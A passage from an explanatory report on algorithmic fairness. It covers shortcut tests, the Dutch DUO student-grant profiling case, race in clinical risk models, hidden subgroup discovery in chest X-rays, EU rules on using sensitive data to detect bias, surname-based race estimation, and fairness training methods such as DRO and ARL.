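Sharma applied the test to six models for eye photographs and chest X-rays. Before matching, removing age and sex reduced AUC in every case, by up to 0.09 for glaucoma in one dataset. After matching, no loss exceeded 0.005, the smallest the test could reliably detect, so Sharma concluded that the models had been using shortcuts. The dataset with the largest loss had only 79 pairs, too few to match on sex as well as age. For an enlarged heart, a small loss remained after matching on age alone and disappeared only after matching on sex too, so it matters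 which attributes are matched. Sharma did not test race.

In the health case, past medical costs probably predict future costs among Black patients and among white patients separately, so the program's inputs would pass under the narrower definition. The harm came from using cost to represent need, so an auditor who examined only the inputs would not find it.

### What a gap in rates leaves open

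A group fairness metric compares final decisions across groups, so it cannot identify the feature that produced a gap. Deleting one feature at a time may not identify it either. Suppose a program flags anyone who has feature 1 or feature 2, and the two nearly always occur together. Deleting either one leaves the gap almost unchanged, even though together they cause all of it.

A metric can also miss a gap, as the DUO figures for 2019 show. Students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk label. But the profile could not score students whose parents' address was unknown, and about 71% of these had a non-European background. Among the students it did score, Algorithm Audit's figures imply that about 48% of those with a non-European background got a high-risk label, compared with about 34% of everyone else.

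A gap between groups also doesn't establish that a practice is unjustified. Under EU law, an organisation can defend indirect discrimination by showing that the practice pursues a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Holstege and colleagues cite a Spanish pension case in which the EU's top court found that treating part-time and full-time workers differently was indirect discrimination, because more than 80% of part-time workers were women. A court could not tell from the same percentage whether another employer had a good reason to treat part-time workers differently.

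The results of DUO's home visits, which it might have cited, cannot establish that students with a non-European background misused the grant more often. In 2014, by Algorithm Audit's figures, about 60% of visits to these students ended in a finding of misuse, compared with about 17% of visits to other students, but staff had not chosen whom to visit at random. DUO had also checked a random sample, but it was too small to settle the question, and the auditors could not examine whether the visits themselves were biased. Students with a non-European background were also three times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a visit that found nothing wrong.

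According to DataGuidance, the Dutch data protection authority ruled that DUO had no objective justification for its risk factors and had therefore broken data protection law. PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) reports that DUO had also failed to evaluate how the algorithm performed. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) classes the profiling as discrimination by socio-economic status as well as race. On that view, selecting students by their type of education would need a justification even if every type had the same ethnic mix.

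### When removing race makes a model worse

Some doctors and researchers want to keep race in clinical models because other medical data can mean different things for different groups. In *Race Corrections in Clinical Algorithms Can Help Correct for Racial Disparities in Data Quality*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2023) studied 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, more than two-thirds of them Black. White participants who reported a family history of colorectal cancer had 1.74 times the odds of developing it within ten years. Among Black participants, a reported family history made no detectable difference. The likely reason is that Black families' records had more gaps, because of what doctors asked and what patients knew, so "no known history" was weaker evidence of low risk.

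The researchers built one model without race and another that included race and let the effect of family history differ by race. The model without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Black people made up 66.1% of the half of participants with the highest predicted risk under that model, compared with 74.4% under the model with race. A clinic that used these predictions to offer screening to the highest-risk half would therefore reach more Black patients if the model included race.

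Overall accuracy hardly changed, with the AUC for Black participants rising from 0.608 to 0.611. The study didn't measure whether anyone would have received more screening or benefited from it. In this model, race is partly a proxy for the quality of a patient's records, so better family histories might make some of the correction unnecessary.

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, asked how often such corrections change a decision. To see how removing race causes errors, suppose that doctors recommend a drug to people whose risk of heart disease is above 7.5%. Among patients with the same age, blood pressure and other measurements, Black patients have a risk of 9% and everyone else has a risk of 6%. If a fifth of these patients are Black, a model without race gives all of them the average:

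0.2 × 9% + 0.8 × 6% = 6.6%

None of them gets the recommendation, including the Black patients who should.

Coots and colleagues used this kind of averaging to remove race from established models of heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. The new predictions underestimated Black patients' risk of heart disease and lung cancer, and overestimated Asian patients' risk of breast and lung cancer. Yet at least 95% of people got the same recommendation with or without race. Most of the rest had risks close to the threshold, where the benefits of treatment barely outweigh its drawbacks. The researchers assumed that the models with race were accurate. A developer who retrained a model with other useful data might lose less by leaving race out.

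Whether to include race matters more when treatment is scarce, because people well above the ordinary threshold can then miss out. If only patients with a heart disease risk above 12% could get the drug, including race would raise the net benefit for Black patients by about 15% in the researchers' example. But including race can also move Black patients down a waiting list. Most laboratories and hospitals have dropped race from the standard estimate of kidney function, partly over concern that the older equation gave Black patients lower priority for transplants.

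## Do the usual categories match the groups that are harmed?

The usual categories often don't match the groups that are harmed. At one Boston hospital, the performance of risk scores often varied more within categories such as "Black" or "Asian" than between them, yet people who argue about race in medical models take for granted that these are the right units of comparison. Researchers have also found poorly served groups that nobody had named, such as patients whose chest X-rays show a pacemaker. Other groups have a name but no legal protection. A method that works for race also may not work for sex or disability.

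### Categories that are too coarse

US hospitals often record only a broad racial category, so Indian and Chinese patients both appear as "Asian", although diabetes is nearly twice as common among Indian patients. In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) checked whether this practice hides failures in clinical risk scores. They used records of about 418,000 emergency department visits at a Boston hospital where patients could choose either a broad category or a narrower one such as "Asian – Korean". The records contain 26 detailed groups within four broad categories.

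The researchers tested five risk scores. Two were existing formulas that use age and vital signs. The other three were models they trained on the hospital's records to predict whether a patient would need admission, would die or need intensive care, or would return within three days.

A broad category can hide a failure. Suppose a model is right about 70% of Korean patients, 90% of Chinese patients, 72% of Cuban patients and 88% of Mexican patients, and the four groups are the same size. Its accuracy is 80% for both Asian and Hispanic patients, so an audit by broad category would show no gap. But the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 10 percentage points among the Asian groups and 8 among the Hispanic groups.

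Movva and colleagues made this comparison for the three models they trained, using four measures of performance. In 9 of the 12 combinations of outcome and measure, the average spread within broad categories was larger than the spread between them, and in some cases more than twice as large. The admission model did worse for Colombian and Mexican patients than for Hispanic patients as a whole, and better for Salvadoran patients.

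Small groups have noisier rates, which could exaggerate the spread within categories. The researchers therefore shrank the broad categories to the size of the detailed groups, measured again, and found the same pattern. A bigger complication is that three of the four measures tended to move with the base rate. For example, the hospital admitted Brazilian patients, whom the researchers counted as white, less often than white patients as a whole. The admission model also missed a larger share of the Brazilian patients who needed a bed. Base rates cannot be the whole explanation, because some detailed groups also differed on AUC, which does not depend on them.

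The same evidence can also indicate different risks for different groups. Triage nurses rate each patient's urgency from 1 to 5. Within three of the four broad categories, the link between this rating and the risk of death or intensive care varied across the detailed groups.

The study covers only one hospital, where 92% of white patients and 83% of Black patients gave only the broad category. The researchers treated the patients in each of these broad categories as a single detailed group, so the results don't show any variation among them.

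### Groups nobody had named

A longer list of ethnic groups helps only if ethnicity, or something close to it, explains the failures. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, searched for poorly served groups without any list. They trained a model to recognise an enlarged heart, using most of a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays, and then proceeded in three steps:

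1. For each image in a separate set, they recorded the model's prediction and a numerical description of the image from CLIP, a general-purpose model that links pictures with text.
2. A clustering program sorted these images into 15 groups with similar predictions and similar descriptions. It had no access to the true diagnoses or to the patients' age, sex or race.
3. They assigned 22,281 new images to the 15 groups and measured the model's performance in each.

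Accuracy ran from 61% to 92% across the discovered groups (the abstract has 90% as the upper figure). Across groups based on recorded facts, such as sex, race, other illnesses and the angle of the X-ray, it ran from 80% to 94%. These are some of the discovered groups:

| Group | What its members had in common | Accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | High scores from the model | 61% | 98% | 98% |
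| A10 | Pacemakers, high scores, X-ray taken from behind | 76% | 77% | 24% |
| A9 | Women, high scores, tubes or other devices | 77% | 59% | 17% |
| A6 | Nothing the researchers could identify | 88% | 22% | 4% |
| A0 | Men with a high body-mass index | 89% | 10% | 5% |
| All images | | 87% | 47% | 6% |

The model's performance on group A5 looks worse than it is. The clustering used the model's predictions, so it could group together images that the model had labelled positive. In any such group, the true and false positive rates will both be close to 100%, however good the model is. The accuracy figure is more informative, and it means that the model was wrong about four times in ten when it flagged an image of this kind.

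Group A0 shows what recorded categories can miss. The model found about half of the enlarged hearts among men and about half among severely obese patients, so an auditor would not have worried about either category. But it found only a tenth of those in A0. Because this group had few enlarged hearts, the true share could be anywhere from almost none to about a fifth.

The researchers noticed the pacemakers in A10 by looking through the images. They retrained the model with a method that concentrates on the worst-performing group, using membership in A10 as the label. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy rates for sick and healthy patients, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on pacemaker cases. Only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations, so this is weak evidence that the retraining worked.

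Most of the discovered groups were more closely related to how staff took the X-ray, and to devices in the image, than to who the patient was. Sex was mildly associated with five of the 15 groups, and the only significant association with ethnicity was for Pacific Islanders in A10. Some differences remain unexplained. Scores in A5 remained high after the researchers accounted for every recorded factor, and two groups with similar profiles differed in accuracy by 6 percentage points.

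An earlier study, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to photographs of skin lesions and found a group of 738 images in which the model was right only 5% of the time. All but 17 of these lesions were harmless, so nearly all the errors were false alarms. The study also tested the method on X-rays with two artificial marks added, one of them a fake hospital tag. The clusters captured the gaps in accuracy that the marks caused, although the method had no information about either mark. Real causes of error are probably subtler than these marks.

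How well a system performs on a group defined by image features can also affect a protected group. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, cite an audit of a breast-screening system that US regulators had cleared. The system performed equally well across race, ethnicity and age, but worse on certain types of image and tumour. They also cite work in which better performance on dense breasts narrowed the gap for Black patients.

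### Groups the law does not protect

In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, the legal scholar Sandra Wachter argues that algorithms routinely sort people into groups that anti-discrimination law does not cover. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI creates unintuitive and unconventional groups to make life changing decisions* gives the examples of job applicants who lose out because of their web browser, or because software tracks their eye movements or sweat during an online interview.

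Wachter says the groups that algorithms create seldom match a protected group. Suppose a hiring program rejects everyone who uses a certain browser. A rejected applicant might have a claim for age discrimination if most of the browser's users are over 60. But if the users are a cross-section of the public, every group metric will look normal and the applicant has no claim.

Her proposal starts from the fact that the law mostly protects traits that people cannot change, or should not have to. Applicants could easily switch browsers, but they do not know that the browser counts against them, so in practice the trait is as fixed as their age. She calls this artificial immutability.

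But every decision rule creates groups, including "people who missed three loan payments". Asking whether people could have known about a trait and changed it separates the payment record from the browser. A general ban on using traits that fail this test would not work, though, because doctors rightly use many signs of illness that patients neither know about nor control.

Mahamadou and colleagues took a more practical route and asked people who knew a system whom it might harm. They interviewed patients, clinicians and developers about three prediction tools at Stanford Health Care, and came away with 11 groups, including these:

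| Tool | What it predicts | Group at risk | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| LabAlert | Whether a repeat laboratory test will give a stable result, so that doctors can skip it | Patients restarting blood thinners after a bleed | Stable results may not last, so doctors want several more days of tests |
| LabAlert | As above | Patients on dialysis | Their results fluctuate more |
| HeartRead | Whether a heart tracing suggests abnormally thick heart muscle | Young Black athletes | Their normal tracings can look like signs of the disease |
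| SendOff | Who is likely to return to hospital within 30 days | Patients with limited English | They may misunderstand instructions about their medicines |

A hospital that compared error rates by race would not have looked for most of these groups. The clinician who raised dialysis said that no problem for racial minorities came to mind.

These are mostly worries rather than findings, because the researchers did not measure how the tools performed for each group. The main exception is a developer's report that earlier versions of SendOff performed worse for frail patients and those with diabetes or mental illness. All three tools also come from one health system.

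The same researchers reviewed 73 studies of fairness in medical AI from 2020 to 2024. Of these, 90% used demographic groups, most often sex and race, and 14% used clinical groups. None looked at patients with limited English or at disability, although the law in many countries protects disability.

### One method for every kind of discrimination

Technical papers on fairness typically call the protected attribute A, set A = 1 for the privileged group, and leave readers to fill in race or sex. Angelina Wang (2025) argues in *Identities are not Interchangeable* that racism, sexism and ableism differ too much for the attributes to be swapped this way. She accepts some shared methods, since a pay gap means much the same thing for women as for disabled workers, but she thinks researchers who move a measure from one attribute to another should have to justify it.

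One of her examples is a test of language models that took stereotypes from the literature and applied each one to every group. "Women should not be in STEM fields" became "Asians should not be in STEM fields", which is close to the opposite of an actual stereotype. Another test compared the treatment of people over 60 with that of younger people. US law protects workers from age discrimination from the age of 40, so the comparison group included people the law protects, such as 50-year-olds. If a model disfavoured everyone over 40, the cutoff at 60 would make the bias look smaller.

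People who fit none of the listed categories also need different handling. Dividing Americans into Black and white leaves out about 11%, and dividing them into men and women leaves out 1% to 2%. An auditor might sensibly count a multiracial person in two racial groups, but counting a non-binary person as both a man and a woman would misdescribe them.

Disability is the hardest case. A yes-or-no category covers everyone, but Wang points out that the people in it may have more differences than similarities. Suppose an employer uses software to score recorded interviews, and selects 60% of applicants without disabilities. Of 100 disabled applicants, 90 have conditions that do not affect speech, and the software selects 60% of them as well. The other 10 stutter, and it rejects them all:

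selection rate = (90 × 60% + 10 × 0%) / 100 = 54%

impact ratio = 54 / 60 = 0.90

The employer passes the four-fifths rule. If it added a few points to every disabled applicant's score to close the remaining gap, most of the benefit would go to applicants the software already treats fairly. The applicants who stutter need a different kind of interview. Splitting disability into finer categories would reveal the problem here, but many conditions are rare, and each can affect people to different degrees. Wang suggests interviewing the people affected to learn about harms that don't show up in an average and to decide which finer categories to measure.

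### Testing whether language models know when groups differ

If the right treatment depends on the group and the setting, a system that ignores groups will sometimes be wrong. The US military draft has applied only to men, and a synagogue may prefer a Jewish candidate for director. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 earlier fairness tests for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault.

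They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets. Half of the questions call for a distinction between two groups, and half call for equal treatment. Two scores summarise the answers:

difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for one

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + unwarranted distinctions)

Both scores are needed because a model that always distinguished between groups, and chose the right group whenever a distinction was called for, would score 100% on difference awareness but only 50% on contextual awareness.

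The researchers tested ten models from 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored nearly perfectly on two popular older tests but seldom exceeded 75% on the new ones. Telling a model to avoid bias usually lowered its difference awareness further. One model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then changed its answer to "neither" when told to be fair.

In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspect that models can recognise such differences but default to equal treatment because it is the easier answer. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, to decide whether group membership should matter before answering. This method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

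The improvement does not show that the models learned to tell the two kinds of question apart. In the first step, GPT-5.6 Luna decided that group membership mattered in 97% of questions about affirmative action and 11% of questions about cultural appropriation, but the correct figure for both was 50%. On two of the four question sets, giving the models the wrong first-step decision hardly changed their final answers.

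Some of the "correct" answers are also open to dispute. The law on the draft can be looked up, but whether employers should make a special effort to recruit Black management analysts is a question of values. Wang and colleagues accept this, and advise users to choose the question sets that match their own values.

### Is race a single variable?

A more basic objection is that an auditor cannot read race off a form as a fixed fact about a person. Race can mean how people describe themselves, how they look or how others classify them. Alex Hanna and colleagues, whom Wang quotes, call it "not a single variable, but many differing and sometimes competing variables". The categories also change. The US census used "Mulatto" from 1850 to 1920, and it separated Pacific Islanders from Asians only in 1997.

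Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann made a related argument about sex in a 2020 paper, *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* Causal models often treat sex as a separate variable that affects other things, such as a student's choice of subject. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that social expectations and roles are part of what the category is, so nobody can change a person's sex in the model and keep those expectations and roles the same. This is a problem for any test based on what would have happened if a person's race or sex had been different.

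The objection affects which data an auditor should collect. If a nurse underrates the pain of patients who look Black to her, the auditor needs data on how she sees them. Buolamwini and Gebru classified faces by skin type because it was more likely than self-described race to affect a camera. For gaps in a family's medical history, where the parents grew up may matter more than perceived race or skin type.

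The size of a reported gap also depends on which categories researchers choose. Mahamadou and colleagues cite a review that found 14 racial classification schemes in 60 fairness papers, none of which matched the US census. They also cite evidence that small changes in definition can double a measured disparity. Movva and colleagues followed census guidelines in counting Brazilian patients as white, but they note that some researchers dispute this. If they had counted these patients as Hispanic, the same errors would have widened the spread among Hispanic patients instead.

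Race is still real as a social category and useful to measure. An employer who throws away applications with names that sound Black to him is using that category, and an auditor needs it to catch him.

### Can anyone invent a group after the fact?

If auditors can go beyond the usual categories, a critic could define a group as the people the model got wrong. One way to prevent this is to fix the rules for forming groups in advance, as Kearns and colleagues do.

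An auditor can also name a single group, and the reason for concern, before looking at the results. The Stanford clinician who worried about patients on blood thinners had a medical explanation, and the hospital could test it on records nobody had examined yet.

When a program finds the groups, some may have poor results only by chance. Bissoto and colleagues guarded against this by testing the groups on separate data and correcting for the number of comparisons. When they repeated the search with a different image model, trained on medical pictures, they again found a poorly served group with pacemakers. This is somewhat reassuring, but both searches used the same X-rays and predictions.

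The traditional categories need checking. A review of 60 papers found that researchers often chose racial categories because the data was available. A company could also merge Korean and Chinese patients into one category after seeing that this hides a gap. Publishing the categories before the audit guards against that manipulation.

A group that passes these tests is real in the sense that the model consistently performs poorly on it. This doesn't establish that the poor performance is unfair, but people may not need to decide that before acting. For example, a hospital that knows its software misreads X-rays that show pacemakers can send those images to a radiologist.

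## What can be done when nobody knows who belongs to which group?

Without membership data, an auditor can estimate which groups people belong to from other information, and a developer can train a model to do better for the people it serves worst. Both methods can fail badly, and nobody can check the results for a particular group without data on who belongs to it. Since July 2026, EU law has allowed more organisations to use sensitive data to look for bias, but it doesn't require most of them to do so.

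### Why the data are missing

Many people decline to say which groups they belong to, as about 60% of the pymetrics applicants did when asked their race. Many companies never ask. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) explain in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* that customers may find such questions suspicious and that company lawyers usually advise against collecting sensitive data unless the law requires it. A company that discovers discrimination and has no plan to fix it also exposes itself to lawsuits.

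The law can also prevent organizations from collecting data on group membership. In *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) cite US rules that bar lenders from asking applicants their race, religion, national origin or sex, with exceptions such as testing for compliance with fair-lending law.

An organisation that wants the data can ask people which groups they belong to, pay staff to label them, or infer their groups statistically. Asking gives the most accurate answers but leaves many blanks. Labelling fills the blanks but is less accurate and costs a lot, though it suits cases where people discriminate by appearance. Inference is cheap and common. None of the three works well for sexual orientation or many disabilities, because people often keep them private, organisations seldom record them, and photographs do not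 reveal them.

### What European law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so comparing men with women is legally easier than comparing ethnic groups. To use data in these categories, an organisation needs an exception, such as the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest set out in law. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) noted that no EU-wide exception covered detecting bias.

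The AI Act of 2024 created one, but *It's complicated* (2025) points out that it applied only to high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring and credit scoring. It also covered only the providers who develop those systems, not the employers and banks that deploy them.

In July 2026 the EU replaced this exception with a broader one, Article 4a, as part of a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus. Under the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), deployers of high-risk systems may now use special-category data to detect and correct bias, and so may providers and deployers of other AI systems. The use must be strictly necessary, and the organisation must meet six conditions:

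1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. Technical limits prevent re-use, and the organisation applies up-to-date privacy protection, such as replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
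6. Its records explain why it needed the data.

Read literally, the fourth condition could stop a company from handing the records to an outside auditor. The fifth could force the company to collect the data again to repeat the test after fixing a problem. Using the data for anything else is also illegal. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) gives the example of an employer who collects ethnicity data to correct bias in recruitment and then uses it for other purposes, which would break both the AI Act and the GDPR.

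The Commission first proposed a looser standard. In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies asked that such processing still be allowed only when strictly necessary, the National Law Review reported. The final deal reinstated that standard, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

Article 4a permits testing but does not require it. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to look for bias in their data, but DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for areas such as employment and education from August 2026 to December 2027. Article 4a also does not require anyone to answer a question about their ethnicity.

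A second omnibus bill would amend the GDPR. Member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, it would allow sensitive data in AI training under new safeguards. Final negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament settles its position, so the GDPR's existing restrictions still apply.

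### Guessing race from a surname and an address

American auditors who lack data on race often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines census figures on who has a given surname with figures on who lives in a given area:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / the sum of the same product over all races

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white. The applicant's postcode is home to 0.03% of all Black Americans and 0.01% of all white Americans. The two products are:

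Black: 0.40 × 0.03 = 0.012

White: 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.006

The probability that the applicant is Black is 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.006), or 67%. The surname alone gave 40%.

The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and area are unrelated. This assumption fails where relatives or recent immigrants with the same few surnames live close together. BISG is also limited to the six racial and ethnic categories of the US census, as Andrus and Villeneuve note, so it cannot distinguish Korean from Chinese patients.

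### How estimated groups distort a gap

An auditor has to turn these probabilities into a comparison between groups. The auditor can pick a cut-off, such as 75%, and treat everyone above it as a member of the group. Another option is to count each person fractionally, so that someone with an 80% chance of being Black counts as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one.

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications from each of two neighbourhoods. In the first, 80% of applicants are Black and the bank approves 40% of all applications. In the second, 20% are Black and it approves 70%. Everyone else is white, and to keep the example simple, the auditor estimates race from the neighbourhood alone:

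| | Black approval rate | White approval rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off estimate | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| Fractional estimate | 46% | 64% | 18 points |
| Truth, if the bank treats neighbours alike | 46% | 64% | 18 points |
| Truth, if Black applicants do 10 points worse than white neighbours | 42.8% | 67.2% | 24.4 points |

The cut-off labels everyone in the first neighbourhood Black and everyone in the second white, so it measures the gap between neighbourhoods instead of the gap between races. The fractional estimate is exactly right if the bank treats Black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood alike. If Black applicants do worse than their white neighbours, the estimate misses that part of the gap because it assigns both groups the neighbourhood's average.

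In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) analysed both estimators mathematically. Their results help explain why earlier studies that used BISG with a cut-off overestimated disparities. They also proposed the fractional estimator, which underestimated the disparity in their tests because approval rates differed between races within the same area. They warn that other data could give different results. In the bank example, the cut-off estimate would also be too low if Black applicants did more than about 19 points worse than their white neighbours.

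Nathan Kallus and other colleagues later asked which true gaps are possible given what the auditor knows. In the example, the bank might have approved 200 white and 200 Black applicants in the first neighbourhood, and 700 white and no Black applicants in the second. It would then have approved 90% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, a gap of 70 points. At the other extreme, it could have approved 600 Black and 500 white applicants, a gap of 10 points in favour of Black applicants. The true gap could be anywhere between these extremes. Surnames would narrow the range by sorting people more finely, but the auditor can find the exact gap only by knowing everyone's race for certain or having evidence about how the bank treats neighbours.

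The same errors affect developers who try to remove a gap. If the bank approved the same share of applicants in both neighbourhoods, the fractional estimate would show no gap, even if a 10-point disadvantage within each neighbourhood left a true gap of 6.4 points. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) found that models trained to be fair to estimated groups could remain unfair to the true ones. Two training methods that allow for errors in the estimates met the fairness criteria for the true groups on average, though not necessarily every time.

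### Training for the worst-served people

Another approach doesn't use groups at all. Ordinary training minimises a model's average loss, or prediction error, so a small group has little influence on the result. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) point out in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* that this influence can shrink over time. If a speech recogniser misunderstands people with a minority accent, some of them stop using it, and the next version learns from even less of their speech. In one simulation, two groups started with about 1,000 users each and similar accuracy, but after 500 rounds of retraining, one group had almost no users left.

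One remedy is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). In its simplest form, DRO minimises the average loss of the worst-served fraction of people, such as the worst-served fifth. If every group makes up at least a fifth of the population, no group's average loss can be higher than that of the worst-served fifth. Lowering the average loss of that fifth therefore limits the average loss of every group, even when nobody knows who belongs to which.

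Suppose a developer is choosing between three models and has data on ten people, six from the north of a city and four from the south. The southerners are mostly from a minority, which the developer doesn't know. The last northerner's record contains the wrong outcome, so a good model will appear to be badly wrong about that person:

| | Losses, north | Losses, south | Average, everyone | Average, worst fifth |
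|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 1.3 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Model 2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 1.3 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| Model 3 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

Ordinary training would choose model 1, which has the lowest average loss. Model 2 is slightly worse than model 1 for the northerners and better for the southerners. But DRO would choose model 3, which fits the faulty record better than model 1 but works worse for all nine other people. The main objection to DRO is that the largest losses may be noise, and the method cannot distinguish a wrong record from a person for whom the model works badly.

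Hashimoto and colleagues use a more flexible version. It considers every way of reweighting the population within a set distance of the original, and minimises the loss under the worst one:

worst-case loss = the highest average loss under any reweighting Q with D(Q, P) ≤ (1/α − 1)²

P is the original population, α is the smallest group's share, and D is the chi-squared divergence, the average squared difference between each person's new weight and the original weight of 1. With α = 0.2, the limit is 16. Putting all the weight on one of the ten people gives a divergence of 0.1 × 9² + 0.9 × 1² = 9, which is within the limit, so the worst-case loss for model 1 is the faulty record's 1.3. In a large population, the same limit allows all the weight to fall evenly on about 6% of people. Covering groups much smaller than the fifth the developer set out to protect strengthens the guarantee but gives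 rare errors more influence.

In a test with crowdworkers who used an autocomplete program, DRO made minority users more satisfied on average than ordinary training did.

### Looking for errors that form a pattern

Lahoti and colleagues tried to avoid chasing noise by having a second program, the adversary, choose which people to emphasise. The adversary sees each person's features and recorded outcome, but not their protected attributes. It gives each person a number f between 0 and 1, which sets how much that person's loss counts:

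weight = 1 + n × f / (sum of f over all n people)

The adversary is trained to maximize the total weighted loss, and the main model is trained to minimize it. The researchers used an adversary that scores people with a linear formula, so it can't easily single out one odd record.

Suppose the adversary in the ten-person example can choose only between north and south. For model 1, it picks the south. Each southerner gets a weight of 1 + 10/4 = 3.5 and each northerner a weight of 1, so the total is 3.5 × 2.0 + 2.0 = 9.0. Picking the north would give about 7.3. The highest totals it can reach for models 2 and 3 are 8.35 and 12.1, so the method chooses model 2, which has the lowest of the three. If the adversary could pick one person, it would put a weight of 11 on the faulty record.

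The researchers compared this method, adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), with ordinary training and DRO. They hid race and sex from the models and used them only to measure the results. The figures are the AUC of the group with the lowest AUC:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | DRO, tuned for overall AUC | ARL | Weighting by known group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 | 0.876 |
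| Law school | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 | 0.772 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 | 0.679 |

ARL beat DRO on all three datasets, but did slightly worse than ordinary training on COMPAS. The last column shows a standard method that uses group labels to give smaller groups more weight. ARL still beat it on two of the three datasets.

Lahoti and colleagues suspect two reasons for the COMPAS result. Records of reoffending contain many errors, and a simple model could predict a defendant's race from the other data only 61% of the time, compared with 90% for Adult and 94% for the law school data. These percentages depend partly on group sizes, since guessing "white" every time would usually be right in a mostly white dataset. But the second explanation makes sense, because ARL can help a group only if its members have something in common that the adversary can detect. ARL therefore relies on proxies,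 which also let a model discriminate without data on race.

To test the effect of noise, the researchers corrupted outcomes in the Adult data, with DRO set to protect any fifth of the population. ARL and DRO did about equally well for women until more than a fifth of the outcomes were wrong, when DRO's performance dropped sharply. ARL also got worse as errors increased, so a simple adversary reduces the problem but doesn't solve it.

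Another remedy is to make DRO less sensitive to outliers, as *DORO* (2021) proposes. A simple way is to discard the largest tenth of the losses before averaging the worst fifth. In the example, this removes the faulty record for models 1 and 2, and model 2 wins with the lowest score, 0.45, against 0.55 and 0.70 for the other two. But this method could also discard a very small group with very large losses.

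The evidence for ARL comes from its designers' tests on three small datasets that already recorded race and sex. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that a company without such data would struggle to tell whether the method had worked. The company would have the same difficulty if it used a search for hidden groups, such as the one that found the pacemaker X-rays, and wanted to know whether a particular minority was doing badly.

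### Whether to collect the data

Andrus and Villeneuve think fairness researchers underrate the risks of collecting demographic data, though they do not oppose collecting it. Governments increasingly request data from companies, and a record of someone's country of birth or language could help officials find people to deport. Even when names are removed, others can sometimes work out whom a record describes. After users of the dating app Grindr learned that it had shared their HIV status with analytics firms, far fewer of them disclosed it.

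Organisations also find new uses for data they already hold. The US government built a tool called PATTERN, partly from demographic data, to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending and plan their rehabilitation. In March 2020, officials told the Bureau of Prisons to use it to help decide whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic, a purpose it was not designed for.

Not knowing who belongs to which group can also do harm. Early in the same pandemic, many US states and local authorities left race out of their COVID-19 records, although the national health agency had asked for it. This largely hid how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were until the data improved. Andrus and Villeneuve describe a cycle in which a technology company starts selling a product, individuals expose blatant discrimination and the company hastily fixes it. Less obvious discrimination can continue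 unnoticed.

An organization can look for gaps between groups without recording everyone's identity. To detect a gap of 10 percentage points between two groups, a company might need only about 400 people from each, since the standard error of the difference would be at most about 3.5 points. It could ask for volunteers, explain the purpose and delete the answers afterwards, though volunteers may differ from other customers. A body that already holds data on group membership can also match it to the organization's records. The national statistics office did this in the Dutch student-grant case, so the grant agency never had to record any student's origins.

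Neither option helps much with traits that few people disclose and that official records leave out. For sexual orientation and gender identity, Andrus and Villeneuve cite a proposal to stop trying to label people more accurately and instead ask queer users how a service treats them. These interviews cannot measure how common a problem is, but they can reveal problems that a company would never have thought to count.

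## What happens to people when a model is adjusted to equalise group rates?

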